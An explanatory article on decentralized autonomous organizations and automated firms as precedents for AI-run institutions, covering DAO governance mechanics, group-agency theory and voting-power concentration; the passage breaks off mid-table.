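# Decentralized autonomous organizations and automated firms as precedents for AI-run institutions

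## What a DAO and an automated firm are

A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a body that keeps its funds and rules in programs on a blockchain and makes decisions by member vote. An automated firm is a business in which software makes most of the operating decisions. DAOs came out of the cryptocurrency world, where people began discussing them in 2013. The first to attract wide attention was The DAO, a 2016 investment fund. Legal theorists have discussed automated firms for longer than DAOs, but these firms have a much shorter history in practice.

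Estimates of how many DAOs exist depend on how they are counted. *Open Problems in DAOs* (Tan, Merk et al., 2023) cites 2022 figures of 1.6 million participants and 16 billion dollars in more than 13,000 DAOs. Many entries in such counts are not functioning organizations. Tally, a website through which DAOs run votes, listed 7,864 organizations in October 2026, and *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev et al., 2026) found that only 3,234 of them had ever recorded a proposal. Almost a third of those 3,234 were tests or abandoned projects.

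### The parts of a DAO

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, without a central administrator. The computers follow a fixed procedure to agree on each new entry, and in practice nobody can change an entry once it has been added. Bitcoin's ledger records who holds which coins. Ethereum, a later blockchain that hosts most DAOs, also stores and runs programs.

A smart contract is a program that runs as written when someone calls it, and it can hold and move money. The Law Commission's *Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs)* (2024), a study for the UK government, gives the typical logic as "if X occurs, then execute step Y", and warns that a smart contract is not in itself a legal contract. A set of smart contracts that provides a service, such as lending or exchange, is a protocol. A DAO often governs a protocol. Some smart contracts then hold the DAO's voting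 rules and treasury, others run the service, and the members may vote to change either.

Votes come from governance tokens, usually one vote per token. Holders can sell them, so anyone with enough money can buy influence. Founders tend to keep a large share, and others get theirs by investing, working for the DAO or buying on the open market. Since few holders have the time to study technical proposals, many assign their votes to a delegate, a person or body that votes on their behalf. A quorum is the minimum voting power that must take part, or vote in favour, for a proposal to pass. A timelock is a forced delay between a proposal's approval and its execution.

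A multisignature wallet is an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders sign. For example, the DAO of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, chose a threshold of nine out of twelve for its security council's non-emergency actions, according to a proposal on Tally. An oracle is a service that feeds outside facts to smart contracts, which cannot access data beyond their own blockchain. A lending protocol needs one to get the price of the assets that borrowers have pledged. If the oracle supplies a wrong price, the contract acts on it as if it were correct.

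### One proposal, from draft to payment

Suppose a DAO governs a lending protocol. Ten million of its tokens exist, its quorum is 400,000 votes and its timelock lasts two days. A member, Ana, wants the treasury to pay a security firm $200,000 to check the protocol's code.

Ana has to write a draft and post it on the DAO's forum. The Arbitrum Foundation's *The lifecycle and anatomy of an Arbitrum Improvement Proposal (AIP)* allots at least seven days to discussion and another seven to an informal poll, the "temperature check". The DAO's constitution, also published by the foundation, recommends both steps but does not require them. Code plays almost no part in either step. Moderators run the forum, well-known delegates indicate what they would support, and Ana cuts the fee to 180,000 dollars. Madhwal and colleagues point out that moderators and prominent delegates can decide which ideas advance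 even where the formal rules let anyone propose.

Someone must then turn the text into an instruction to the treasury contract, with an amount and a recipient's address. The software will carry out this instruction even if it differs from the text, so a wrong address would send the money to a stranger. Many DAOs accept a formal proposal only from an account with a minimum amount of voting power. Ana has too little, so a delegate has to sponsor the proposal. At Arbitrum, three more days pass before the contract takes a snapshot of how many votes each account holds and voting opens.

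Holders and delegates then vote. Suppose the quorum is 400,000 votes, and they cast 390,000 in favour and 130,000 against. If all votes count towards the quorum, the total of 520,000 meets it and the proposal passes. If only votes in favour count, the proposal falls 10,000 short and fails despite its three-to-one majority. A high quorum also doesn't guarantee that many people must agree. Madhwal and colleagues note that one large delegate may be able to meet a demanding quorum alone, and that a quorum higher than all the votes delegates hold can halt governance.

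Once Ana's DAO has counted all votes, someone sends the transaction that places the proposal in the timelock. This starts a two-day delay, the same as at ENS, a naming service for Ethereum addresses. During the delay, someone should compare the queued instruction with what the members thought they were approving. The delay helps only if a person spots a problem and a person or body has the authority to cancel the instruction.

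When the two days are over, the payment still isn't made automatically, because a smart contract runs only when called. The usual remedy, described in a developer's grant application to the Stellar Community Fund, is to let anyone trigger a proposal that has passed. The applicant argues that nothing would otherwise guarantee its execution. Once someone makes the call, the contract checks that the vote passed and the waiting period is over, then pays the security firm its fee. A person still has to read the firm's report to judge whether it did a decent job. Arbitrum's whole process, which includes further waiting periods, typically takes at least 42 days. In that time, people would have done everything except count the votes, block early execution and transfer the money, which the software would have handled.

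Many DAOs automate less than this. Their members vote on a website or in a chat group, and the result takes effect only if the signers of a multisignature wallet then make the payment, or developers change the code to match. The Law Commission observes that this difference affects how certain the token holders' rights are.

### From the autonomous corporation to the DAO

The phrase "decentralized autonomous organization" predates Bitcoin. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) traces it to the 1990s, when it referred to networked devices in the home and to a style of leaderless protest. The modern idea was first called a "decentralized autonomous corporation." According to Stan Larimer's *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics*, the programmer Dan Larimer coined that term in September 2013, and three articles on it appeared within two weeks. Early advocates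 promised an incorruptible company that would run without human involvement and that no state could regulate.

In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, Vitalik Buterin (2013), who co-founded Ethereum the next year, observed that industry had automated companies from the bottom, replacing manual workers with machines and leaving the managers in place. He asked whether one could remove the management instead. A company's mission statement would become code that earns revenue, pays people for tasks and finds hardware to run on. Bitcoin was a crude prototype. It had 21 million "shares" and a payroll of 25 bitcoins to one random worker about every ten minutes, but its only information about the world was the time.

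The difficulty was deciding who would run the code, because the owner of a single machine could switch it off or rewrite it to take the money. Buterin considered spreading control over a thousand computers, any 501 of which could together sign a payment. But at about 70 bytes per signature, each payment would take up 35 kilobytes, and Bitcoin's software by default rejected transactions over 10 kilobytes. Buterin turned instead to a cryptographic method that splits one key into shares. In the working DAOs that came later, the key holders are often a dozen people rather than a thousand machines.

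*DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (Buterin, 2014) broadened the term "corporation" to "organization". It classified organizations by whether people or software make the decisions at the centre, and whether people or software do the work at the edges.

| | Humans at the edges | Automation at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation at the centre** | DAO | AI |
| **Humans at the centre** | Ordinary organization, or "decentralized organization" if its rules run on a blockchain | Robots |

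AI thus has its own cell, next to the DAO. A DAO needs people for the tasks its software cannot do, and the software sets the terms on which they deal with it, while an AI in this scheme needs no people at all. Buterin's low-end example of such an "autonomous agent" was a computer virus. A more benign example was a cloud-computing business that earns money, rents more servers and copies itself onto them. The most advanced was a system able to enter new industries by itself. Buterin also required an organization to have internal capital. File-sharing software such as BitTorrent is therefore an application rather than an organization, because it owns nothing it could use to reward anyone.

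Buterin found it hardest to distinguish a DAO from a decentralized organization, because whoever controls the information behind a decision effectively makes the decision. The people who supply data to a corporation run by code could collude to report a huge delivery of computing power that never happened, and the code would pay them all its funds. Buterin therefore distinguished the two by how participants regard collusion. They consider it a fault in a DAO, but in a decentralized organization a majority that colludes to get its way is using the system as intended. Bitcoin mostly qualified as a DAO, but when its ledger accidentally split in 2013, the operators of the large mining pools agreed in a chat room which branch should survive. Because the community accepted this, Bitcoin was a decentralized organization by Buterin's test during those hours.

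Under Buterin's 2014 test, nearly all the bodies now called DAOs are decentralized organizations rather than DAOs, because their token holders vote and the majority is supposed to prevail. But the term was also used more loosely from the start. Hassan and De Filippi quote Ethereum's founding paper, also by Buterin, in which the members of a DAO have the right to spend its funds and modify its code. A company in which AI agents manage and people do the physical jobs fits the 2014 definition of a DAO more closely than most of today's DAOs do, whether or not it uses a blockchain.

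### The automated firm

Company lawyers had separately proposed firms managed by software. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) recounts several of these proposals. Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a "personless corporation" that would reinvest its profits and sponsor friendly politicians so promptly that it would pass a Turing test for companies. In 2019, Martin Petrin described a "fused board", in which a single piece of software would replace all the directors.

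Automated work and automated decisions are easy to confuse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) rates AI's role in AI research and development on a six-level scale, from no involvement to full autonomy, and reports that the leading laboratories are close to handing over the execution of the work. As of November 2026, AI wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic adopted. OpenAI's research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. A company could have AI do this much of its work, but it would not be an automated firm if people still chose every product, price and partner.

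A simple program can run a business without making many of its decisions. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) discusses a newsletter whose software collects news stories, distributes them and wins new customers with no human action after the set-up, but whose manager settled nearly everything in advance. AI agents, which are language-model systems that plan and act over many steps, make it possible to hand over choices that nobody has settled beforehand. Some founders plan around this. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) describes Swan AI, a start-up whose three founders aimed for 30 million dollars in yearly recurring revenue with more than twenty agents and no further employees. The founders still set the goal, and there is no sharp point at which such a business becomes an automated firm.

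### Three senses of "autonomous"

Much of the disagreement about these bodies comes from the word "autonomous", which has at least three meanings.

"Autonomous" can mean free of outside control. Gandorfer and Micheler (2025), in *Decentralized Organizations*, find this sense in the libertarian movements behind blockchain technology, which wanted independence from states, courts and established companies. One of their examples is Shapeshift, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder dispersed its governance to escape regulation.

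"Autonomous" can also mean executed without human action, as when a smart contract pays out because a condition holds. A vending machine is autonomous in this sense, but it doesn't make decisions. Gandorfer and Micheler regard both independence from the law and automatic execution as aspirations that DAOs have only partly met. The Law Commission also concludes that most DAOs are not fully autonomous in practice.

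In the most demanding sense of "autonomous", an organization can form or revise plans as circumstances change. Buterin's cloud business that moves into new industries would qualify, but Bitcoin does not, because the only part of its own operation it can change is the difficulty of mining.

An organization can have one of these properties without the others. An AI agent that runs a shop may choose its own stock and prices even though its owner can shut it down at any moment. In a DAO, automatic execution works against self-direction. Code that nobody can interrupt also cannot adapt to a bug or a new law, so designers tend to make their contracts modifiable, which gives humans back the power to change course. An AI agent at the centre would ease this conflict, because software could then do the adapting.

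### Why they serve as precedents

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that AI research has concentrated on individual agents, although the behaviour of many agents together also depends on the institutions that govern their dealings. Organizations staffed mostly by AI are too recent to have much of a record beyond trials such as AI-run shops. DAOs, however, have held large sums under software-executed rules for a decade, and researchers can often reconstruct their proposals, votes and payments from public data, which is seldom possible with a company's board. They are an imperfect precedent because people made the decisions in nearly all of these cases, so the record is better evidence about rules, delays and overrides than about how AI agents would behave in those roles. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) warns that people would have poor control if agents took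 over roles inside DAOs, because agents confined to a DAO's own data could miss changes in the wider economy, and owners who trusted them too much could miss those changes too.

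## What makes a group an agent, and whether a DAO qualifies

An agent is something that has goals and acts to achieve them. People are agents, and so are most animals. Philosophers have long disputed whether an organized group can be one too, over and above its members. People talk as if it can, saying that a company wants to cut costs or that a church believes in forgiveness, though such remarks may only be shorthand for what the managers or the clergy think. If a DAO is an agent, its own goals and view of the world should help explain what it does; otherwise, the explanation lies with the people who write the code, cast the votes and hold the keys.

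### List and Pettit's conditions

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave an influential account in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Earlier writers such as John Searle had concentrated on intentions that several people share. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes List and Pettit's account as more functionalist, meaning that it focuses on what a group's internal states do. On this view, a group can be an agent even if its members share neither beliefs nor desires.

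*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for agency. An agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. A person meets all three conditions when they believe there is tea in the kitchen, want tea and go to get it.

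The states must also fit together well enough to guide action. Nobody can act on the belief that the treasury is both full and empty. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes this as an agent reliably forming its beliefs and reliably acting on them to fulfil its desires.

List and Pettit's stock example of an agent is a simple robot that keeps bottles, cups and glasses upright on a table. It scans the table top, and when a bottle is lying on its side, the robot rolls to it, grips it and lifts it, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape and distance. The scan supplies the robot's representations, the upright position is its goal, and its wheels and grippers let it act. Odd lighting may mislead it about where a bottle is, or it may knock a glass off the edge. Pettit allows for both kinds of failure, since an agent needs to be reliable only in normal circumstances.

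A sunflower also pursues something by turning to follow the sun. Pettit denies that it is an agent, because it copes only with changes in the sun's angle, while the robot copes with much more variation. He relies on intuition to judge how much variation is enough and offers no measure, so whether simple automatic systems are agents remains open to argument.

### What a group needs in addition

Pettit's 2023 paper sets out five elements of group agency. One is purposive flexibility, the ability to pursue a goal across varied situations, which the robot also has. Pettit gives the example of people on a beach who form a human chain and save a child in danger in the water. They act together but aren't a group agent, because nothing in the way they are organized settles what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A company or a club,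 by contrast, has procedures for working out what to do in new situations, "a plan, as it were, for making plans". These procedures have to keep working when the members change.

Pettit also thinks that people can form a group agent only if they go along with it intentionally, at least in the weak sense of foreseeing that what they do contributes to the group's performance. Ants and bees, by contrast, serve the colony more or less automatically. People need not be willing, so a worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation still counts.

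The members go along with a voice that states the group's goals and beliefs and assigns the work, an idea Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes. In the simplest case, the voice belongs to one spokesperson, whose statements give the group its attitudes once the members acquiesce, rather than reporting attitudes it already had. But Pettit warns that one could describe such a group as a single powerful individual whom others serve. Most groups therefore need to construct a voice from the views of many members, which is difficult.

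Pettit's last element is the capacity for commitment. A person who reports an intention and then fails to act on it can say that they misread their own mind or that they changed it. Someone who avows an intention gives up the first excuse, and someone who pledges it gives up both. A group's authorized voice cannot misread the group's mind, because what it says determines that mind, so its statements of intention are automatically avowals. The group can also make pledges if the reward for being trusted is large enough to hold it to its word. Pettit thinks this capacity is probably essential for groups that deal with creditors, customers and workers.

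The idea that procedures can turn individual acts into a group's acts predates List and Pettit's book. In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that companies have an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of offices and their powers and rules for recognizing which decisions are the company's own. Under such rules, words that were only a director's remark over dinner become company policy if the board adopts them as a resolution. Pettit regards French's structure as broadly the same as the organizational structure in his and List's account.

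### Behaviour and inner workings

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a group is an agent if an observer can predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. He calls this way of predicting the "intentional stance", and counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" by it as an intentional system. A volcano doesn't qualify because we can predict it better with physics. List prefers a realist view, in which successful prediction is good evidence of agency, but a thing is an agent only if it actually meets the three conditions.

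The same division appears in work on AI systems. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea contrasts accounts on which representing a goal just means showing a certain pattern of behaviour with accounts that require real internal representations. Shea argues that realists, who take the second view, should also require some unity of purpose.

List argues that group agency is real because social scientists cannot make sense of some groups without treating them as agents. Economists model a firm as maximizing profit, and political scientists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game. If an explanation requires some property, we have a provisional reason to believe that the property exists. List restricts the argument to groups whose behavior cannot be explained without treating them as agents. This excludes the pedestrians on a street, as well as workers on strike,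 whose joint action one can explain person by person.

Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, accepts that we learn about group agents by interpreting them, but rejects the common view that an interpreter can treat the group as a black box. Corver thinks the main evidence should be what the members involved in the group's decisions believe and intend.

DAOs make this dispute unusually concrete because their outward behaviour is public but the people behind the accounts are often unknown. Suppose one person secretly controls most of a DAO's votes through twenty accounts. The votes on the ledger would be so consistent that an observer could predict them very well by treating the electorate as a single agent, so Dennett's test would count the electorate as an agent. An interpreter who followed Corver and looked inside would find that all the relevant intentions belonged to one person.

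### Majorities that contradict themselves

An honest electorate with no hidden controller can look much less coherent. Suppose three blocs hold all of a DAO's tokens and agree that it should fund a grant if and only if the grant is affordable and worthwhile. They vote on whether the grant is affordable, whether it is worthwhile, and whether the DAO should fund it.

| Bloc | Share of tokens | "We can afford the grant" | "The grant is worthwhile" | "Fund it" |
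|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 35% | Yes | No | No |
| C | 25% | No | Yes | No |
| **In favour** | | **75%** | **65%** | **40%** |

Each bloc's views are consistent, but separate majorities hold that the grant is affordable, that it is worthwhile, and that the DAO should not fund it. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma and traces it to a paradox that legal scholars found in courts with several judges. A group that follows its members' majority on each issue can't be sure of keeping its views consistent.

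Pettit's own example has three people with one vote each. The unequal token holdings here give the same result, because any two blocs together hold more than half the tokens and no bloc does alone, so C has as much voting power with 25 percent as A has with 40.

In practice a DAO might vote only on whether to fund the grant, which leaves the clash hidden in the voters' reasons. The clash becomes visible when the DAO votes on each point in a separate proposal. In March the holders might approve a budget with room for the grant, in April they might approve a strategy that calls for it, and in May they might reject the grant itself. Anyone who had relied on the first two votes would think the organization was confused, even though each voter had been consistent.

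Now suppose that A buys 11 percent of the tokens from B, so that A holds 51 percent, B 24 and C 25. All three statements pass, with 75, 76 and 51 percent, and the contradiction disappears. It can't return while A keeps those tokens, because A's vote now settles every question and A's views are consistent. The drawback is that the group's view is now just A's view.

No other distribution of tokens gives the same guarantee. To see why, suppose that there are no ties, so exactly one of any two opposing camps has a majority, and that majority voting never produces a contradiction. Then if two coalitions each hold a majority, the members they share must also hold one. Otherwise those members could be the only voters who accept both premises, as A was at 40 percent, and the dilemma would return. Now consider a majority coalition with the fewest possible members. If it had two or more, it could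 be split into two smaller parts, and neither would hold a majority. Everyone outside the first part would then hold a majority. But that group shares only the second part with the original coalition, so the second part would have to hold a majority too, which is impossible. The smallest majority coalition is therefore a single holder with more than half the tokens.

This is a special case of a wider result. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can satisfy all of the following demands when the issues are connected as they are here:

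- it accepts any combination of individually consistent views;
- it treats all members alike;
- it settles each statement by the votes on that statement, in the same way for every statement;
- it always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgments.

Later theorems replace equal treatment with the weaker condition that no member be a dictator. A DAO in which one member owns 51 percent of the tokens fails even that condition. Pettit concludes that the problem affects roughly any procedure that builds the group's view on each issue from the members' views on that issue.

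A higher threshold solves only part of the problem. If a DAO adopted a statement, or its denial, only with more than two thirds of the votes, it could never adopt all three of the conflicting positions above. Three majorities of that size must share at least one voter, who would have to hold all three positions. But the DAO would often have no view on a question. In the example, it would hold that the grant is affordable but have no position on whether the grant is worthwhile or whether to fund it.

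Pettit's preferred remedy is to treat each vote as provisional. The members vote, then adopt the result if it is consistent with their earlier votes. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict and discuss which to give up. In the example, they might decide that the grant is unaffordable after all, or fund it even though 60 percent voted against it. A group that cannot agree on any revision fails as an agent and may have to dissolve. The members may also have a committee do the checking, and even let it dictate the revision.

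If proposals recorded how they depend on one another, a program could flag the clash, or a contract could pay out the grant as soon as both premises passed. But someone would still have to choose which vote to abandon, or agree in advance that the premises take priority. In Pettit's view, this choice gives a group a mind of its own, whereas simple majority voting only gives it positions that could be calculated from its members' separate opinions.

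### Three candidates for the agent

Few philosophers or lawyers have applied these ideas to DAOs. Tan and colleagues list whether DAOs are moral agents among the open problems in their survey. Lybeck's law thesis, *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations as Legal Persons* (2022), discusses group agency and concludes that DAOs can be legal persons, which is a different question from whether they are agents. Lybeck also concedes that the breadth of the term "DAO" leaves some ambiguity.

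The term "DAO" is itself ambiguous. *Blockchain and the emergence of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (Santana and Albareda, 2022) collects definitions from several disciplines, and they describe quite different things. In 2018, Primavera De Filippi and Aaron Wright described an organization run entirely by code, not by humans or group consensus. In 2019, Berg and colleagues emphasized control by the owners. De Filippi's 2021 definition, published with Samer Hassan, moved the emphasis from code to people, describing a DAO as a system that lets people coordinate and govern themselves through self-executing rules.

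The agent in a DAO could be the code alone, the token holders as an electorate, or the whole organization. The whole organization includes the code, the voters, the core team that maintains the protocol and, in many DAOs, an emergency council. The council is a small group whose keys can pause or change the protocol without a full vote.

| Requirement | Code alone | Token holders | Whole organization |
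|---|---|---|---|
| Representations | Stored records and oracle data | Majority judgments, if put to a vote | Oracle data, staff research, forum debate and votes |
| Goals | Those that designers built in | Whatever commands a majority | Mission, budgets and standing policies |
| Capacity to act | Yes, once someone calls it | Only through code or signers | Yes |
| Consistency | High within its rules | Guaranteed only if one holder has over half | Possible if someone reconciles decisions |
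| Flexibility | Slight | Moderate | Greatest of the three |
| Members' acquiescence | No members | Doubtful for some speculators | Clear for staff and active voters |
| Commitment | Carries out promises that others make | Can make promises, but a new majority can reverse them | Can make promises, keep them and answer for failures |

### The code alone

A lending protocol's code compares quite well with the robot. It records every loan and receives asset prices through an oracle. When a borrower's pledged assets lose too much value, the contract lets other people buy them and uses the proceeds to repay the debt. The oracle is like the robot's receptors, a fully backed loan is like an upright bottle, and the sale is like the lifting arm. The code handles loans of many sizes, backed by many kinds of asset, and applies its rules more consistently than most committees do. False prices can cause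 errors, as bad light can for the robot, but Pettit's robot still counts as an agent despite such errors, so an occasional oracle failure doesn't disqualify the code either.

The oracle is a very limited form of perception, though. A trader who sees an absurd price can check the news or ask a colleague, but the contract has only the number. Programmers can make the contract use the median of several sources, but a false price still goes through if most of them are wrong. The contract also runs only when called, whereas the robot scans its table continually. One could count the people and programs that call the contract as part of the system, but that would give up the claim that the code alone is an agent.

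A more serious difficulty is that the contract's rules are fixed. If nobody wants to buy the pledged assets, a bank manager who wanted the lenders to get their money back might renegotiate the loan, wait for a better market or look for a private buyer. The contract keeps offering the assets on the terms its programmers chose. It appears to pursue repayment under the conditions they foresaw, but in other conditions it follows its rules even when they prevent repayment. Pettit requires flexibility only in the situations a system is organized to handle, so someone who considers the contract an agent could reply that a market without buyers isn't one of them. But the more situations one excludes in this way, the more the contract resembles the sunflower.

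If a DAO's code counts as an agent, it is hard to see why a thermostat doesn't. A thermostat has a sensor that responds to the temperature, a setting for the temperature it should maintain, and a switch that turns on the heating. On a lenient reading, these are a belief, a desire and a capacity to act. Bitcoin has a similar mechanism. Every 2,016 blocks, its software compares the time those blocks took with a target of two weeks and makes mining harder or easier. If this is enough for agency, there have been agents on blockchains since 2009, and calling a DAO an agent tells us almost nothing about institutions.

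One reply is to accept the result. List allows agents to range from very simple to complex, so a thermostat could be a very simple agent. The other is to insist on the more demanding parts of the theory. The thermostat already does poorly on Dennett's requirement that treating a system as an agent should predict its behavior "voluminously", because doing so predicts nothing that couldn't be predicted from its wiring diagram. Pettit also expects an agent's attitudes to be interconnected. An organization that learns it has lost half its treasury, for example, should reconsider its hiring, grants and reserves, including in ways that nobody listed beforehand. A lending contract stores far more numbers than a thermostat does, but its programmers have fixed which numbers affect which others. The second reply is better because it keeps the concept of an agent useful, and on that reading ordinary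 smart contracts are not agents.

Even on the lenient reading, the code would not be a *group* agent, because Pettit uses that term only for people who combine to pursue shared goals. Code has no members who could acquiesce in anything.

The code does best on commitment. A contract that pays a developer every month will apply the agreed terms each time, provided nobody can change it. Pettit uses "commitment" as game theorists do, for staking something on one's words, and a smart contract can hold the stake. But someone still has to decide that the promise is worth making. Pettit's account also involves presenting oneself as reliable and owning up to failures that one can't excuse. If the contract pays the wrong address, only people can apologize and make up the loss.

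### The token holders

Unlike the beach rescuers, the electorate has a standing procedure for dealing with new matters. Members can propose a merger, a lawsuit or a new line of business that the founders never thought of, and a vote gives the group a position on it. Hobbes believed that a majority could serve as a group's voice in this way. Pettit reads Hobbes's proposal as allowing the whole membership to settle general questions and leave the details to smaller bodies, much as DAOs do with delegates and committees.

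The discursive dilemma is the main objection to counting a DAO as an agent. Unless one person holds a majority of the votes, nothing in the voting rule prevents the electorate from adopting inconsistent views that no agent could act on. If one person does hold a majority, the DAO's views are consistent because they are that person's views. Voters in a DAO without a majority holder may still agree enough to avoid conflict, and this may be common when the DAO has a narrow purpose, but its coherence then depends on its members' opinions, which can change.

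They can change especially fast because membership is for sale. If C in the original example sells its 25 percent to A, A has 65 percent and the grant goes ahead. If C sells to B instead, B has 60 percent, and the official view becomes that the grant is affordable but not worthwhile, though neither the grant nor the treasury has changed. Turnover alone doesn't disqualify a group, since companies have changing shareholders too, but Pettit requires a group to revise its attitudes in response to circumstances and to keep doing so when its personnel change. New shareholders in a company usually have to work through a board and managers, who keep most policies running in the meantime, while a bare token electorate has neither.

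Trading also makes it unclear who acquiesces. Someone who knows that their tokens carry votes and is content to let others decide arguably goes along with the group in Pettit's passive sense, but a speculator who has never heard of the votes does not. Both kinds of holder are hard to count, because one person can use several accounts and an exchange can hold tokens for thousands of customers. Tan and colleagues list "Who are the actual members of a DAO?" among the questions that are hard to answer from public blockchain data.

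The electorate needs help to act. If a passed vote releases money through a smart contract, the holders come close to acting directly, though only on instructions that someone else has drafted. If the vote only advises the signers of a multisignature wallet, the signers can refuse. The electorate also needs help to keep its promises. A resolution to support a project for three years counts as an avowal, but next month's majority, which may consist of different people, can repeal it. The holders can prevent this by placing three years of funding in a contract that nobody can alter. They then keep their promise through the code, which is a reason to consider the holders and the code together.

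### The whole organization

Each part of a DAO supplies something the others lack. Suppose an oracle reports that a pledged asset has lost half its value in an hour. The core team investigates whether the price is genuine, and the council pauses new loans in the meantime. Delegates debate a rule change on the forum, the holders vote, and the contract applies the new rule to every loan. Together, they respond flexibly to an event that nobody had written a rule for, using more evidence than a single number. They can also do the reconciling that Pettit says a group needs, for instance when the core team warns that a proposal conflicts with last year's budget. If the DAO has a foundation, the foundation can sign contracts and answer complaints on its behalf.

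List and Pettit's theory allows an agent to be partly human and partly software. List argues that agency can exist in biological, electronic or social "hardware", and expects technology to blur the boundaries between the three. Santana and Albareda describe DAOs as an entanglement of people and machines, and borrow the term "conjoined agency" for what people and machines do together.

French's decision structure fits the DAO as a whole well. The DAO's chart of powers covers who may propose, vote, queue and cancel, and its recognition rule is unusually explicit, since anyone can check on the ledger whether a proposal met the quorum. But the DAO's code and the text its members debated can conflict. If a queued payment carries the wrong address, paying a stranger is the DAO's decision under the software's rule but a mistake according to the text. A company would resolve this by appealing to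 its policies, which a DAO can do only if its members accept some authority beyond the code. The same problem arises with the council. If it pauses the protocol under powers that the members have accepted, the pause is an act of the DAO, much as a minister's emergency order is an act of the state. Key holders who exceed those powers are acting for themselves.

Critics can object that this candidate relies on the core team for all the difficult work. Pettit's warning about the dictator also applies to small groups. If five developers write every proposal, the voters always approve, and the council consists of the developers' friends, then the agent may be the developers, with the DAO as their instrument. A useful test is whether the organization's goals and policies would survive if those five left. They usually would in a well-established company or church, but they might not in a young DAO.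 Measurements showing that a few people hold most of the votes add to the doubt.

A DAO may also fail to meet Shea's requirement of some unity of purpose. Developers may care about the technology, borrowers about cheap loans, and many token holders only about the token's price. List argues that groups in general can still be agents when their members disagree deeply, or even struggle for power, as long as explaining what the group does requires treating it as an agent.

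Nobody seems to have shown that explaining what a DAO does requires treating it as an agent. Santana and Albareda reviewed 121 publications and found four main theoretical perspectives: transaction costs, collective action, the relation between owners and those who act for them (confusingly called "agency theory"), and the entanglement of people with technology. Tan and colleagues place the economics of DAOs within the theory of the firm, and Gandorfer and Micheler combine that theory with Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. List cites the theory of the firm in support of group agency, but means the version that models a firm as a single profit-maximizer. The versions that Tan and colleagues cite include one that treats a firm as a "nexus of contracts" and another that treats it as a private market, and both explain the firm through dealings between individuals.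 List's argument from indispensable explanations therefore has little support so far in the case of DAOs, though they may still be agents, since the field is young and few researchers have tried explaining them that way.

The whole organization is still the best candidate for the agent, though DAOs probably differ a great deal. One with a settled mission, people who reconcile its decisions and policies that outlast its founders meets List and Pettit's conditions about as well as a club or a small company does, but a token with a voting page and three active developers does not. Past votes alone are weak evidence of agency, because Pettit's test concerns what a group would do in circumstances it hasn't yet met. Tan and colleagues suggest, for a different purpose, putting working DAOs through exercises like fire drills to see how they cope with a crisis, an internal disagreement or the loss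 of key participants. Such drills would also help in judging agency. If a DAO kept to its goals in a drill that removed its main developers, it would be harder to argue that the developers had been the agent.

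## Voting records: who decides in working DAOs

Researchers have used public DAO voting records to test whether members decide together. Most studies find that a handful of accounts could decide nearly everything, but there is much less evidence that those accounts often overrule the rest.

### How concentrated the votes are

Madhwal and colleagues collected data on the DAOs listed on Tally on 5 October 2026. They removed tests, abandoned projects, duplicates and DAOs whose tokens they could not match to a market price. This left 54 DAOs, of which 52 had data on delegates. The largest delegate held a median of 42 percent of the delegated votes, the five largest held 89 percent and the ten largest 98 percent. The largest delegate's share ranged from 5 to 100 percent across DAOs.

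Two other measures also show that voting power is concentrated. The median Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of delegates who together hold half the votes, was two. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squares of all the shares. Its median was 0.25, the same as if four delegates each held a quarter of the votes.

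A delegate with 42 percent of the votes doesn't have a majority, but can still decide the outcome when turnout is low. The other delegates hold 58 percent, so they can outvote the largest only if they cast more than 72 percent of their votes against it.

A large delegate may represent thousands of people or just one rich holder. Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Compound, a lending protocol, count a token's vote only after its holder has assigned it to a delegate, but holders may name their own accounts, as Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs. Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, tried to distinguish these cases using data from March 2022. Delegates who got less than half of their votes from any one account held about 60 percent of delegated votes at ENS, but under 10 percent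 at Uniswap and Compound.

An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. Fritsch and colleagues traced token transfers between accounts and found groups of accounts that probably have a single owner. The rules encouraged this, because a holder who wanted to support two delegates had to split their tokens between two accounts. Counting each group as one owner would make the true concentration higher than the measured one. Accounts that exchanges hold for their customers have the opposite effect.

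The sample of 54 favours survivors, because a DAO that had failed by October 2026 was less likely to have a usable price record. Even so, only 25 of the 54 had completed a vote in the previous year. The figures also describe a single day, and delegations can shift without any change to the rules. Other samples show the same general pattern. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, using token balances from September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. *Slaying the Dragon* cites an analysis by Cong and colleagues of 342 DAOs, in which voters who each cast more than 5 percent of the votes on a proposal controlled 76 percent of the voting power.

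### Who can meet a quorum alone

A quorum is supposed to stop a few people from deciding while everyone else is away. To see whether it does, Madhwal and colleagues calculate the "effective quorum coalition", the smallest number of delegates, counting down from the largest, whose combined votes reach the quorum. Suppose a DAO has a quorum of 400,000 votes and five delegates.

| Delegate | Votes | Running total |
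|---|---|---|
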